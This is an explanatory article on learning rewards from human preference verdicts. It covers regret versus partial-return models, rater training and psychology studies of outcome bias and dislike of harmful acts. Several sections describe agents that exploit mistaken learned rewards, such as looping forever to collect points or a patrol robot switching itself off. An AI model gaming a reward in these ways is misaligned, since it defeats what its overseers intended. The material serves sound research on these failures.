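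Knox and colleagues also tried this in simulation, with 3,000 synthetic verdicts in each of several small towns. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, and risky exits gave either a high or a low reward with equal probability. Agents trained on regret verdicts did nearly as well as possible in every town. When a risky exit gave 1,000 or −50, which is much better on average than the safe exit, agents trained on partial-return verdicts failed in all ten towns, with or without random errors in the verdicts. When it gave 100 or −1,000, they failed in all ten towns if the verdicts had no errors and succeeded in all ten if the verdicts had random errors.

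The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it guarantees the right behaviour only in the world where the rater judged. A prize of 11 and a prize of 1,000 produce the same error-free regret verdicts, since the gamble is worth taking either way. If the chance of winning later fell to one in four, the prize would have to be at least 30 to justify the risk, and the agent couldn't work out from the old verdicts whether it was.

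### Using advantages as rewards

Most developers kept algorithms that assume partial return instead of switching to the regret model. When raters judge by regret, these algorithms learn approximate advantages and then treat them as rewards.

Treating exact advantages as rewards does no harm. Shaping theory gives one reason, and Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, adds a shorter proof that also covers tasks involving chance. No action has an advantage above 0, so an agent's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if every action the agent takes is a best one under the true reward.

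The proof holds however much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead would act perfectly, because the numbers already account for each action's later consequences. The developer could therefore skip reinforcement learning and have the agent take whichever action has the highest number. Computer scientists call this acting greedily, and TAMER did much the same with predicted praise in 2009.

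In tests on 100 small grids, an agent learned faster from advantages estimated from verdicts than from the true reward. Always picking the action with the highest estimated advantage did better still, since it needed no trial and error.

### Loops that pay by mistake

Real estimates contain errors, and some matter much more than others. In the corridor, comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of the estimates, so the estimates can easily all be too high.

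| Error in every number | Step right | Step left | Round trip | Agent that adds up rewards | Agent that acts greedily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | −2 | Finishes | Finishes |
| 0.5 too high | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Finishes | Finishes |
| 1.5 too high | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Never finishes | Finishes |

Once the error exceeds 1, a round trip has a positive total reward, and an agent that adds up rewards will repeat it forever. A single bad estimate can have the same effect. If the algorithm overrates only the step from cell 1 to cell 2, by 2.5, each round trip between those cells gives a total reward of 0.5. The greedy agent still walks straight to the goal in all these cases, because moving right still has a higher estimated reward than moving left in every cell.

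Errors in the other direction can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose a robot should patrol a building indefinitely. Each step of the patrol has an exact advantage of 0, and switching itself off has an exact advantage of −5. If both values are estimated 0.1 too low, patrolling adds −0.1 at every step without end, while switching off adds −5.1 only once, so the robot switches itself off.

Knox and colleagues predicted from this that the total for the best loop in a task would determine which method does better. If that total is positive, an agent that adds up the learned numbers will avoid finishing, and if it is negative, the agent will try to finish. According to the preprint, they tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents did almost perfectly.

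In the simplest remedy, the algorithm extends some clips past the end of the task, adding steps in which nothing happens and the reward is fixed at 0. Suppose one corridor clip shows the agent entering cell 4, followed by one such empty step, and another shows it walking from cell 1 to cell 3. The agent makes no mistake in either clip, so a rater who judges by regret calls them equal. If the number for every other step were too high by some amount c, the first clip would score c and the second 2c, so the scores can match only if c is 0.

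The van study had already shown how much this matters with human verdicts. In the first round of data, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the end of the trip, so the penalty for each move cancelled out. An algorithm that assumed partial return could therefore assign a positive reward to driving around. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, its van scored −12.7, while the regret algorithm's scored 0.999. After the researchers added clips that ended early, both algorithms produced near-perfect driving when they had plenty of verdicts. With only 20 to 90 verdicts, the regret algorithm succeeded more often.

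This remedy assumes raters think nothing of value happens after the end. A van that has made its delivery could start on the next one, and a rater who had that in mind would give different answers. In the 2023 simulations, the empty steps also reduced the errors but did not remove them, so the learned numbers still had an arbitrary bias towards finishing or carrying on.

A developer could instead subtract the highest number in each state, so that the best action always gets exactly 0. In 90 small grids, this made the two methods perform identically. But the subtraction is safe only if raters judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the learned numbers in cells 0, 1 and 2 of the corridor are −1 for every move. Subtracting the highest turns them all into 0, and the agent then gains nothing by walking to the goal.

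That leaves acting greedily, which Knox and colleagues prefer. But as with TAMER, the agent will be lost when a road closes. Their paper ends by warning readers not to "close your eyes, clench your teeth" and trust the partial-return model just because it usually works.

### Why rewarding value is worse

According to Marklund and colleagues, an algorithm that mistakes advantages for rewards goes wrong only if its estimates are inaccurate, whereas mistaking values for rewards can ruin an agent's behaviour even when the estimates are perfect.

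The difference is easiest to see in a loop. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves, so the changes in value cancel over a loop, as they do in shaping, and only the true rewards remain. Going from cell 2 to cell 3 and back gives a total of −2 in both advantages and true rewards. With exact advantages, a loop's total is positive only if its total true reward is positive.

If the algorithm uses value itself as the reward, it subtracts nothing. The agent earns 9 for entering cell 3 and 8 for returning to cell 2, and it can repeat this round trip indefinitely, earning 17 each time. Entering cell 4 earns 0, because no reward lies beyond it. The agent therefore never finishes, even though the value estimates are exact.

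The result therefore depends on how much of the starting point's value the raters subtract, and the fitted weights suggest about half. Suppose raters judged single steps in the corridor with those weights, and the reward model could store a separate number for each step. It would learn about 3.2 for the step from cell 2 to cell 3, 1.8 for the step back, and 4.2 for entering cell 4. A round trip between cells 2 and 3 would then earn 5 points, so an agent that maximized its total reward would keep walking back and forth. A greedy agent would still go to the goal, because all its available steps start from the same cell.

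The van in the 2022 study didn't fall into this trap, but its reward model could hardly have caused that. The model learned only six numbers, for features such as road surfaces and coins, so it could not record that one stretch of plain road was closer to the destination than another. The 2023 experiments did allow a separate number for every move in every cell, but they used synthetic raters that judged by exact regret. Neither study used human judgments to train a reward model flexible enough to reflect the raters' foresight.

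## Teaching raters to judge one thing at a time

Nobody had taught the van raters how to judge a clip, and they considered both the money earned in it and the van's prospects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments to see whether they could get such raters to judge by a single quantity. They kept the objective the same, and every rater still learned the full price list. The researchers changed only the help they gave raters in using that list to make a choice.

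### Numbers, lessons and wording

The most direct help was to show raters the calculated values. One group of Mechanical Turk workers saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw only the clips. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. Developers couldn't do this in a real project, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward function, which they hope to learn from the feedback.

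In the next experiment, raters instead had a lesson in working out either the "score so far", which is the partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn. They practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on the last 12, and then judged 50 pairs on their own. Trained raters had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", while the control group said which path they preferred, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the more direct question. In a follow-up, raters took the same lesson in the town and then judged clips from a space game with different prices.

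The last two experiments changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers then repeated the test in the town with tunnels, where a good decision can turn out badly, but replaced the question about immediate outcomes with "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make raters score expected results, meaning the money earned plus the change in the van's prospects.

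The table shows the share of answers that match the target model's ranking of the two clips. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift. For the last column, the researchers learned reward functions from many subsets of the answers and counted how often these led the van to drive almost perfectly.

| Help given | Target | Raters (helped, control) | Match in control group | Match with help | Learned driving, compared with control |
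|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 49% | 75%* | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 56% | 76%* | Better |
| Lesson | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76%* | Worse |
| Lesson | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75%* | Better |
| Lesson, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86%* | Better |
| Lesson, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% | Better |
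| Wording | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65%* | Better |
| Wording | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% | Better |
| Wording, with tunnels | Expected result | 10, 10 | 68% | 69% | Better |
| Wording, with tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

Showing raters numbers and giving them lessons clearly works, at least in the game where they learned the rule. Rewording the question has much less effect. It got some raters to focus on what happened in the clip, but it didn't make their answers fit regret any better. That fit had less room to improve, since untrained raters in the later experiments already matched regret in about 70% of their answers.

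Training on partial return carried over to the space game, but training on regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to fatigue. Raters in the regret group found it harder to concentrate and thought they were worse at the calculation. But they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.8 for partial return). The partial return result suggests that people can ignore the future when told to, even if they aren't convinced they should.

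These studies are small. Their significance tests treat each answer, rather than each person, as a data point, and in all but the first experiment the answers came from nine or ten people per group. The researchers also dropped anyone who had not understood the task, including 33 of 60 people in the first wording experiment. In the first lesson experiment, they dropped nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the lesson may not have been the only difference between the groups' remaining raters.

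### Looking ahead and judging a decision

The lesson on regret taught people to look ahead, which isn't quite the same as judging a decision. To apply its rule, "biggest possible final score," raters predict the result. When chance plays no part, that prediction and regret rank these clips the same way, so a rater can follow the rule without thinking about decisions.

Only the tunnel experiment could test whether raters can set luck aside, and asking them about "better decision-making" did not help them do so. Asking which path they would "prefer to start with" moved their answers significantly towards regret, though it was not meant to. Nobody in these experiments was taught to judge decisions in a town where chance affected the outcome. So there is good evidence that people can learn to score only what happened in a clip, but hardly any yet that they can learn to score a decision regardless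 of how it turned out.

The one "Worse" in the table is for raters who had learned to count only the score so far. They gave the answers the partial-return algorithm expects, yet it learned worse driving from them than from untrained raters. The cause was probably a shortage of clips that end early, as in the first round of the van study. When the researchers added 50 computed verdicts on pairs in which one clip ended early, the results improved for every group. The same algorithm had done well without these verdicts on answers from raters who looked ahead, perhaps because it had learned advantages and used them as rewards. Correcting how people judge can therefore reveal a shortage in the data that mattered less when they looked ahead.

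### When people state the objective themselves

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave their raters an objective, whereas Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked participants to write one. The participants, most of whom had never taken a course on AI, watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, or a self-driving car that had to charge its battery and deliver a passenger. They then specified an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward function. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward function, they used a grid to assign points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

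| Task | People | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the objective | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| The same, with videos that mark facts as they become false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Navigation task only, with points for facts and not for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict behaviour from a given objective | 15 | 93% | 91% |

The researchers had expected goals to be easier than reward functions. Participants agreed, and took an average of 82 seconds for a goal and 149 for a reward function, but they got most of their goals wrong in the main study. Their usual mistake was to include a means. For example, they would list "the robot is holding the suitcase", which makes the goal impossible to achieve because the robot puts the suitcase down before the end.

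Many reward functions probably contained means too, but they were marked more leniently. Rani and colleagues accepted a reward function if a robot that maximized it would do what the video showed, so a reward function could give points for picking up the suitcase and still be accepted. About a third of all the reward functions (36%) were correct but gave points for more than was necessary. The researchers say that robots in these tasks couldn't get stuck in loops. In a task with a loop, such as the virtual dog's path, points for picking up a suitcase could teach a robot to pick it up repeatedly.

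Much of the participants' trouble seems to have come from not understanding what the form was asking for, so it would be wrong to conclude that people can't tell an end from a means. They were describing somebody else's video, and a person who ticks "holding the suitcase" may just be retelling it. In a version where the video showed the suitcase no longer being held, the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%, although only five people took part in that version.

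### What a second label buys

A developer can give a quality its own label instead of teaching raters to ignore it. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared a language model's answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the researchers also collected a single overall preference for comparison. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness labels and 67% of the safety labels, but only 62% of the overall ones. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

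The second label also let the developers train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit, and tighten or relax the penalty for harm as training went on. A model trained on overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less. This only indirectly supports separating results from conduct, because helpfulness and harmlessness are both objectives.

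The instructions have to specify what raters should ignore. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, instructs raters to score helpfulness "exclusively" by how well an answer solves the problem and to disregard any effort to discourage harm.

Researchers who evaluate agents on websites and computers have come closer to separating results from conduct. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and answered three questions about each: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. An agent that buys the right product and several others would pass on the goal and fail on side effects. On a subset of runs labelled by two people, the two agreed about success 89% of the time. Lù and colleagues give no such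 figure for side effects, which may be harder to judge. When they had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, answer the same questions, only about 7% of its flags for side effects were correct.

Giving raters separate labels doesn't guarantee that they will judge outcome and conduct separately. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, annotators had to mark a run unsafe if it included a listed unsafe action, whether or not the agent finished the task, so a good result couldn't excuse bad conduct. But their definition of success covered "the final outcome and the agent's execution", so conduct could count under both labels.

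Labeling each step may not measure conduct at all. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, which shows that a run's success does not determine the quality of its steps. However, they counted a step as bad if it made success less likely, a criterion close to the advantage in reinforcement learning. A step that people find objectionable in itself could still count as good if it helped the run succeed.

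### Asking for the reason

Asking raters for their reasons could show what their choices alone don't, such as whether Alice took the vegetables for their taste or for her health. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a method based on this idea, using choices between mushrooms and between flights. People chose an option and said which features had mattered, and the program treated the other features as irrelevant to them. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, for example, the program swapped how heavy the two mushrooms were and recorded the same preference again, which gave it more data without another comparison from the person. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, and the additional question did not significantly increase people's effort.

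These were single choices with no later consequences, so none of the features was a means to a later outcome. In a longer task, a rater could truthfully say they chose a clip "because the agent is on the ladder" and still be naming a means. A useful follow-up question would be whether they would choose the same clip if the ladder led nowhere.

A developer can also tell the rater which feature to judge before they choose. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had 12 people compare the movements of a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The arm had to hold the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. In half of the conditions, the robot told people which of these it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. These prompts significantly improved the learned reward, and people reported less work.

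Some raters disliked the restriction, and one wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. That doubt points to a real drawback of narrow questions. In simulations where only one feature needed clarifying, they helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more were asked. Answers about distance from the person show that more distance is better, but not how much spilled coffee to accept in exchange for it.

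### A procedure for finding out what a rater is judging

No study has tested a complete procedure, but the parts fit together. A developer can ask about one thing at a time, in separate rounds:

- **Result:** "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered this wording but did not test it. It rules out the future more firmly than "immediate outcomes" does.
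- **Decision:** "Which agent chose better, given what it could know at the time?"
- **The act itself:** "Would you still object if this always turned out well?" Someone who says yes dislikes more than the expected consequences, and the objection belongs in the objective.

Raters should also be told to report their judgement rather than try to teach the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

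Before the real task, raters can judge pairs whose correct answers the developer knows. The pairs below use the town where a tunnel is equally likely to lead to a cell beside the destination or to a sheep. Taking the tunnel is a bad decision in every case.

| Pair of clips | Better result | Better decision | Answer that indicates mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vans drive three moves on plain road, one towards the destination and one away | Tie | Towards | "Towards" for the result: the rater is counting prospects |
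| Two vans enter the tunnel, and one delivers while the other hits a sheep | The delivery | Tie | "The delivery" for the decision: the rater is counting luck |
| Two vans start two moves away and both end up with $48, one by road and one through the tunnel | Tie | Road | "Road" for the result: the rater is counting conduct |
| From ten moves away, one van delivers through the tunnel while the other drives two moves closer | Tunnel | Road | The same van for both questions |

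Raters normally make a few mistakes, so the pattern of answers matters more than any single one. A rater who sees no difference and picks at random has about a 1% chance of choosing the van that drives towards the destination at least nine times out of ten.

It also helps to repeat some pairs on another day, swap left and right, and reword the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend such checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) to find answers with no real preference behind them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But they point out that consistency checks can't detect a rater who always understands the question differently from the developer. For example, a rater who counts prospects every time would pass all the repeat tests but fail the first row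 of the table.

In the real task nobody knows the true reward, but the developer can still test raters with questions whose right answer is a tie, whatever the rater wants. The developer can show two different routes to an identical final situation and ask which final situation is better, or show the same choice followed by good luck and by bad luck and ask which choice was better. These tests are safer than relying on the reasons people give, which psychologists have found to be unreliable.

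Raters who mix the two can practice with feedback in the practice town and try again. If they keep judging by what could happen next, the developer can keep their answers and use a preference model that accounts for those prospects. Some questions should still ask for an overall preference, because narrow questions don't show how people trade one thing off against another.

The final check is to see what behaviour the learned rewards produce. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a way to do this when the true reward exists only in the rater's head. Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked for a reason, and the researchers learned a separate reward function from each set. Each student then watched the best behaviour under each reward function in ten test environments and said which they preferred.

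## Disliked acts and disliked results in psychology experiments

A rater who would object to an act even if it always turned out well seems to dislike the act itself. Psychologists have tested for this kind of dislike without relying on people's own explanations. They take an act that normally hurts someone, remove the harm, and measure how much people still dislike the act.

### Pretend violence

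The main experiment in *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) had 108 participants. One group imitated five violent acts. They hit a male assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica handgun in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Each time, the experimenter told them that the act was pretend and harmless. They then held the hammer or the gun for a minute and thought about what they were going to do.

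A second group watched someone else perform the same acts. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or knocking the dust out of a hand broom. The researchers measured how strongly each person's blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance rises when the vessels narrow, which is a sign of unpleasant stress.

| Group | Average change in resistance before the act | After the act |
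|---|---|---|
| Performs pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watches pretend violence | +34 | +10 |
| Makes harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

Everyone knew that nobody would get hurt, so an expectation of harm can't explain the first group's reaction. They may have imagined the harm anyway, but the people watching could imagine the same victim and reacted much less. The gap was already there in the minute before the first act, when the average change was about 90 for those about to perform it and about 30 in both other groups.

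The evidence has weak points. The researchers excluded the bodily measurements of 33 people, mostly because of faulty equipment or implausible readings, and individual reactions varied a lot. Some performers may also have worried about hurting the assistant by accident.

Both groups exposed to pretend violence reported feeling worse afterwards than the third group, but performers did not report feeling significantly worse than watchers. The questionnaire covered their general mood at the end of the session, so this is only weak evidence that people can fail to notice a dislike that shows in their physical responses.

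Raters of machine behaviour, like the people who watched, do not perform the act themselves. A strong reaction to firing a replica gun therefore gives little reason to expect that raters would mark down a clip.

### Measuring the two dislikes separately

People might dislike an act they only watch if they judge it by imagining themselves doing it. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, tested this by asking people how much various events would upset them. Some events were violent but harmless, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife whose blade retracts. Others involved harm but no violent act, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Participants also judged how wrong it would be to harm or kill one person to save several others.

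The table shows how strongly each dislike correlated with condemning the harm. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect relation.

| Set-up | People | Dislike of acts | Dislike of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in one sitting | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Moral judgements made two to three years earlier | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Separate groups for acts and outcomes, with many unrelated questions mixed in | 73 each | 0.49 | 0.15 (not significant) |

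In the first set-up, dislike of acts and dislike of results predicted equally well who would condemn the harm, but Miller and colleagues suspected that people had noticed the connection between the questions. When the researchers made the connection harder to notice, only dislike of acts still predicted this. Even the highest correlation, 0.49, leaves about three quarters of the variation between people unexplained.

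The dilemmas may have hidden the effect of people's aversion to bad outcomes. Someone who can't bear to see suffering has reason both to spare the one victim and to save the others, and the two reasons may cancel out. *Not just bad actions*, a reply to the study, argues that concern about bad outcomes contributes to people's verdicts on such dilemmas.

In their last experiment, Miller and colleagues removed the trade-off. They described a terminally ill man who asks to die and listed 23 ways of killing him, including pills, a pillow and a gunshot. One group rated how wrong each method would be, and another rated how much the man would suffer. A third group imagined acting out each method in a film, with no risk of harm, and rated how much doing so would upset them.

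How upsetting a method was to act out had almost no correlation with how much suffering people expected from it (0.13). But both ratings correlated strongly with how wrong the method seemed (0.66 for the act and 0.68 for the suffering). Together they accounted for 79% of the differences in how wrong the methods seemed. These figures are based on averages over about 50 people, so the ratings may predict a single person's verdict less well.

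This design is useful to developers even though mercy killing has little in common with rating a robot. The researchers asked different people about the act and the result, so no participant had to separate the two. A developer could ask one group about an agent's act in a setting where it has no consequences, ask another group about the consequences alone, and see which answers better predict a third group's overall verdicts.

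How much weight people give to an act and to its result also seems to depend on how the case is presented. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, participants who physically acted out a dilemma chose to harm one person for the greater good more often than people who judged a written version. In one experiment, acting it out meant pushing a device that felt like a human body in virtual reality. One proposed explanation is that seeing the victims makes their deaths weigh more than the unpleasantness of the act. If so, a rater who watches an agent's act but only reads about its results might give the results too little weight.

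### How a means comes to be disliked for itself

In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) explains the two dislikes by two ways of learning that computer scientists had already described in reinforcement learning. A model-based learner uses a model of what leads to what to work out the likely results of each action, then chooses the action with the best results. A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest number. This takes far less calculation, but the number doesn't record why the action was good or bad.

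After each experience, the model-free learner moves its number for an act part of the way toward the value of the result. Suppose a child pushes other children, and each push ends in tears and a scolding worth −10. If the number starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way each time, it falls to −3 after the first push, −5.1 after the second and −9.7 after the tenth. The number would still be −9.7 in a later situation where a push would save several lives.

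Value also spreads backwards from a reward to the steps that lead to it. Once pressing a lever has produced food often enough, the learner treats the press as a reward in itself, and then values whatever leads to the lever. A person who had often fetched the key in Montezuma's Revenge might come to feel good about reaching the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues blamed the algorithm for mixing reward with value, but if Cushman is right, raters do some of the mixing themselves before they give a verdict.

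Experiments with rats show that an action can keep its stored value after the reason for that value has gone. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest in the food, then return it to the lever. The rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants under some conditions but stops under others, so rats seem to have both kinds of learning.

It would be odd to conclude that a rat that keeps pressing a lever when full has lever pressing as its objective. It is similarly doubtful that a person who gets upset when stabbing a colleague with a stage knife, but has no objection to plays, has avoiding the act as an objective. If asked whether they would still object to the act if it always turned out well, they might say yes because it upsets them, or no because they think it is fine. A developer would be safer asking whether the system should avoid the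 act even then, and how much it should give up to do so.

Cushman applies the same account to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of switching it to a side track where it will kill one person. Few approve of pushing someone in front of it to stop it, although one person dies either way. People's dislike of pushing explains part of the difference. But in earlier experiments, about half of the difference came from the victim's role in the plan, because the pushed person's death is a means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

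His explanation is that people store values for the steps of a plan as well as for movements. Pushing requires the step "harm a person", which has usually ended badly, while the other plan only requires "divert the trolley". If a rater reasoned this way, their judgments would be hard to capture in a reward function, because a reward for states and actions is the same for two agents that make the same movements with the same results, even if one needed the harm and the other merely accepted it.

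Many acts that people find unpleasant, such as cleaning a blocked drain, don't strike them as wrong, so moral judgement must involve something besides stored dislike. There is also little direct evidence that people with different experiences of reward and punishment make different moral judgements, as the theory would predict. Cushman listed an untested prediction that people will think it worse to push someone to their death with the hands than with the buttocks, because using the hands is a more typical way to do harm. Most people who recoil from firing a replica gun have never shot anyone, but Cushman suggests that they can acquire the dislike from films or from being told what guns do.

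Applying the theory to raters requires a further inference, because nobody grows up being scolded for the things software agents do. Raters may therefore be as likely to feel too little dislike as too much. Cushman and colleagues point out that pressing a button to release a bomb doesn't look or feel like violence and may not provoke the reaction that a rubber knife does. Most harmful things a computer program can do look more like pressing a button than using a knife.

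### The same decision after good and bad luck

A rater can also make the opposite mistake and blame a sound decision for an unlucky result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have an operation that will raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The operation succeeds in one version of the case and kills him in the other.

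The operation is a reasonable gamble. If survivors live another 15 years on average, it offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without it. Because the students knew the odds, they learned nothing more about the decision from the result. They still rated decisions higher when they had turned out well.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people from Mechanical Turk. The students in 1988 had rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and gave it again. In the new study each person saw only one version, and the effect was larger.

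| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after death |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

People might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included, which could excuse their ratings. Baron and Hershey therefore tried simple bets decided by a roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

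They also tested whether the bias persisted when the loser had reasoned better. Students imagined that a classmate was betting on red cards for both of them. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery. In one version, the classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, sensibly switched to the ordinary deck, and lost again. In another, the classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck and also switched, which made less sense, but won again. Of the 29 students who read about the losing classmate, 12 became less willing to let the classmate make the next bets and three became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, one became less willing and 13 became more willing.

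These experiments are much closer to a rater's work than the rubber-knife experiments are, because participants read about a decision and rate it with a number. Participants in the 2023 study also came from the same online marketplace as the van raters, who also let luck affect their ratings when the question mentioned "better decision-making".

The damage to a reward model depends on which clips raters see. Suppose they rate an agent's choice as the 2023 participants rated the physician's. If successes and deaths appear at their true rates of 92% and 8%, the average rating is 0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45, or about 1.70. If the developer shows equal numbers of each, the average drops to 1.13. Luck can average out over many representative clips, but not if the developer collects failures for raters to study. A small sample may instead include no disasters and make a reckless choice look safe.

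Directing raters' attention to the decision first may help somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew their attention to the decision-makers' intentions. A developer can also stop the clip before the result appears, as long as the rater knows the odds.

### Do people know what they judged?

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether the result should affect their ratings. Seven said it should not, but as a group they still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the result, but all four had also rated successes higher.

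Online participants in the 2023 study took a different view. Only 44 said that the result should not count, and most of the others said that it should. Even those 44 gave decisions an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. Some of the people who said the result should count may have thought the question was about possible results, which any good decision takes into account. But a developer who wants raters to judge only the decision can't assume that they are trying to do so and are influenced by the result only by mistake.

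*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a mistake similar to the one the students made about their own ratings. Shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they picked the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

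In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

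The choice of face mattered little to participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people would miss a swap in something they cared about. But many raters don't care much about the clips they judge either. *Aligning to Illusions* applies the method to people who compare answers from language models, secretly reversing some of their choices. It concludes that the way developers ask for a preference may shape the answer, and that current safeguards don't address this.

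Other recent evidence is more favourable to people's self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which participants made a series of choices between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices which features each person had weighed and how, and compared this with the person's report. Accuracy varied, but many people were highly accurate, more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

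They were also more accurate than informed observers, as Morris and colleagues report. If people only guessed at their own reasons as an outsider would, the observers should have been just as accurate.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The stockings' position influenced people even though nobody would think of it as a reason, whereas people openly consider the features of a home. A rater can therefore probably say whether speed or safety mattered more to them in a set of clips, but may not notice the effect of luck or of which clip was on the left.

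A rater's reason may be accurate but name only a means, as when a rater mentions the ladder. The developer can check the reason against the rater's further choices, as Morris and colleagues did. For example, a rater who says they dislike a robot's route only because it might break something should stop marking the route down when there is nothing the robot could break.

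## Raters who are wrong about how the world works

A rater can know what they want and still approve of the wrong behaviour because they are mistaken about what it will lead to. The delivery van study couldn't show this, since its raters had learned the town's rules and passed a quiz on them. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return in 2024 to deal with such mistakes.

### A treasure and an exit that isn't there

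Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A single row of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, is enough to show the problem. The robot starts in cell 1 and the treasure is in cell 6. As in the corridor, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the treasure gives 10. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to cell 0. In clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 3.

Cell 0 is a dead end, so a rater who knows the grid should prefer clip B. Another rater wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This rater therefore thinks cell 0 is one step from the treasure.

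| | Rater who knows about the wall | Rater who believes in the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cell 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Value of cell 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Bootstrapped return of clip A | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Bootstrapped return of clip B | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| Chance of choosing A | 12% | 95% |

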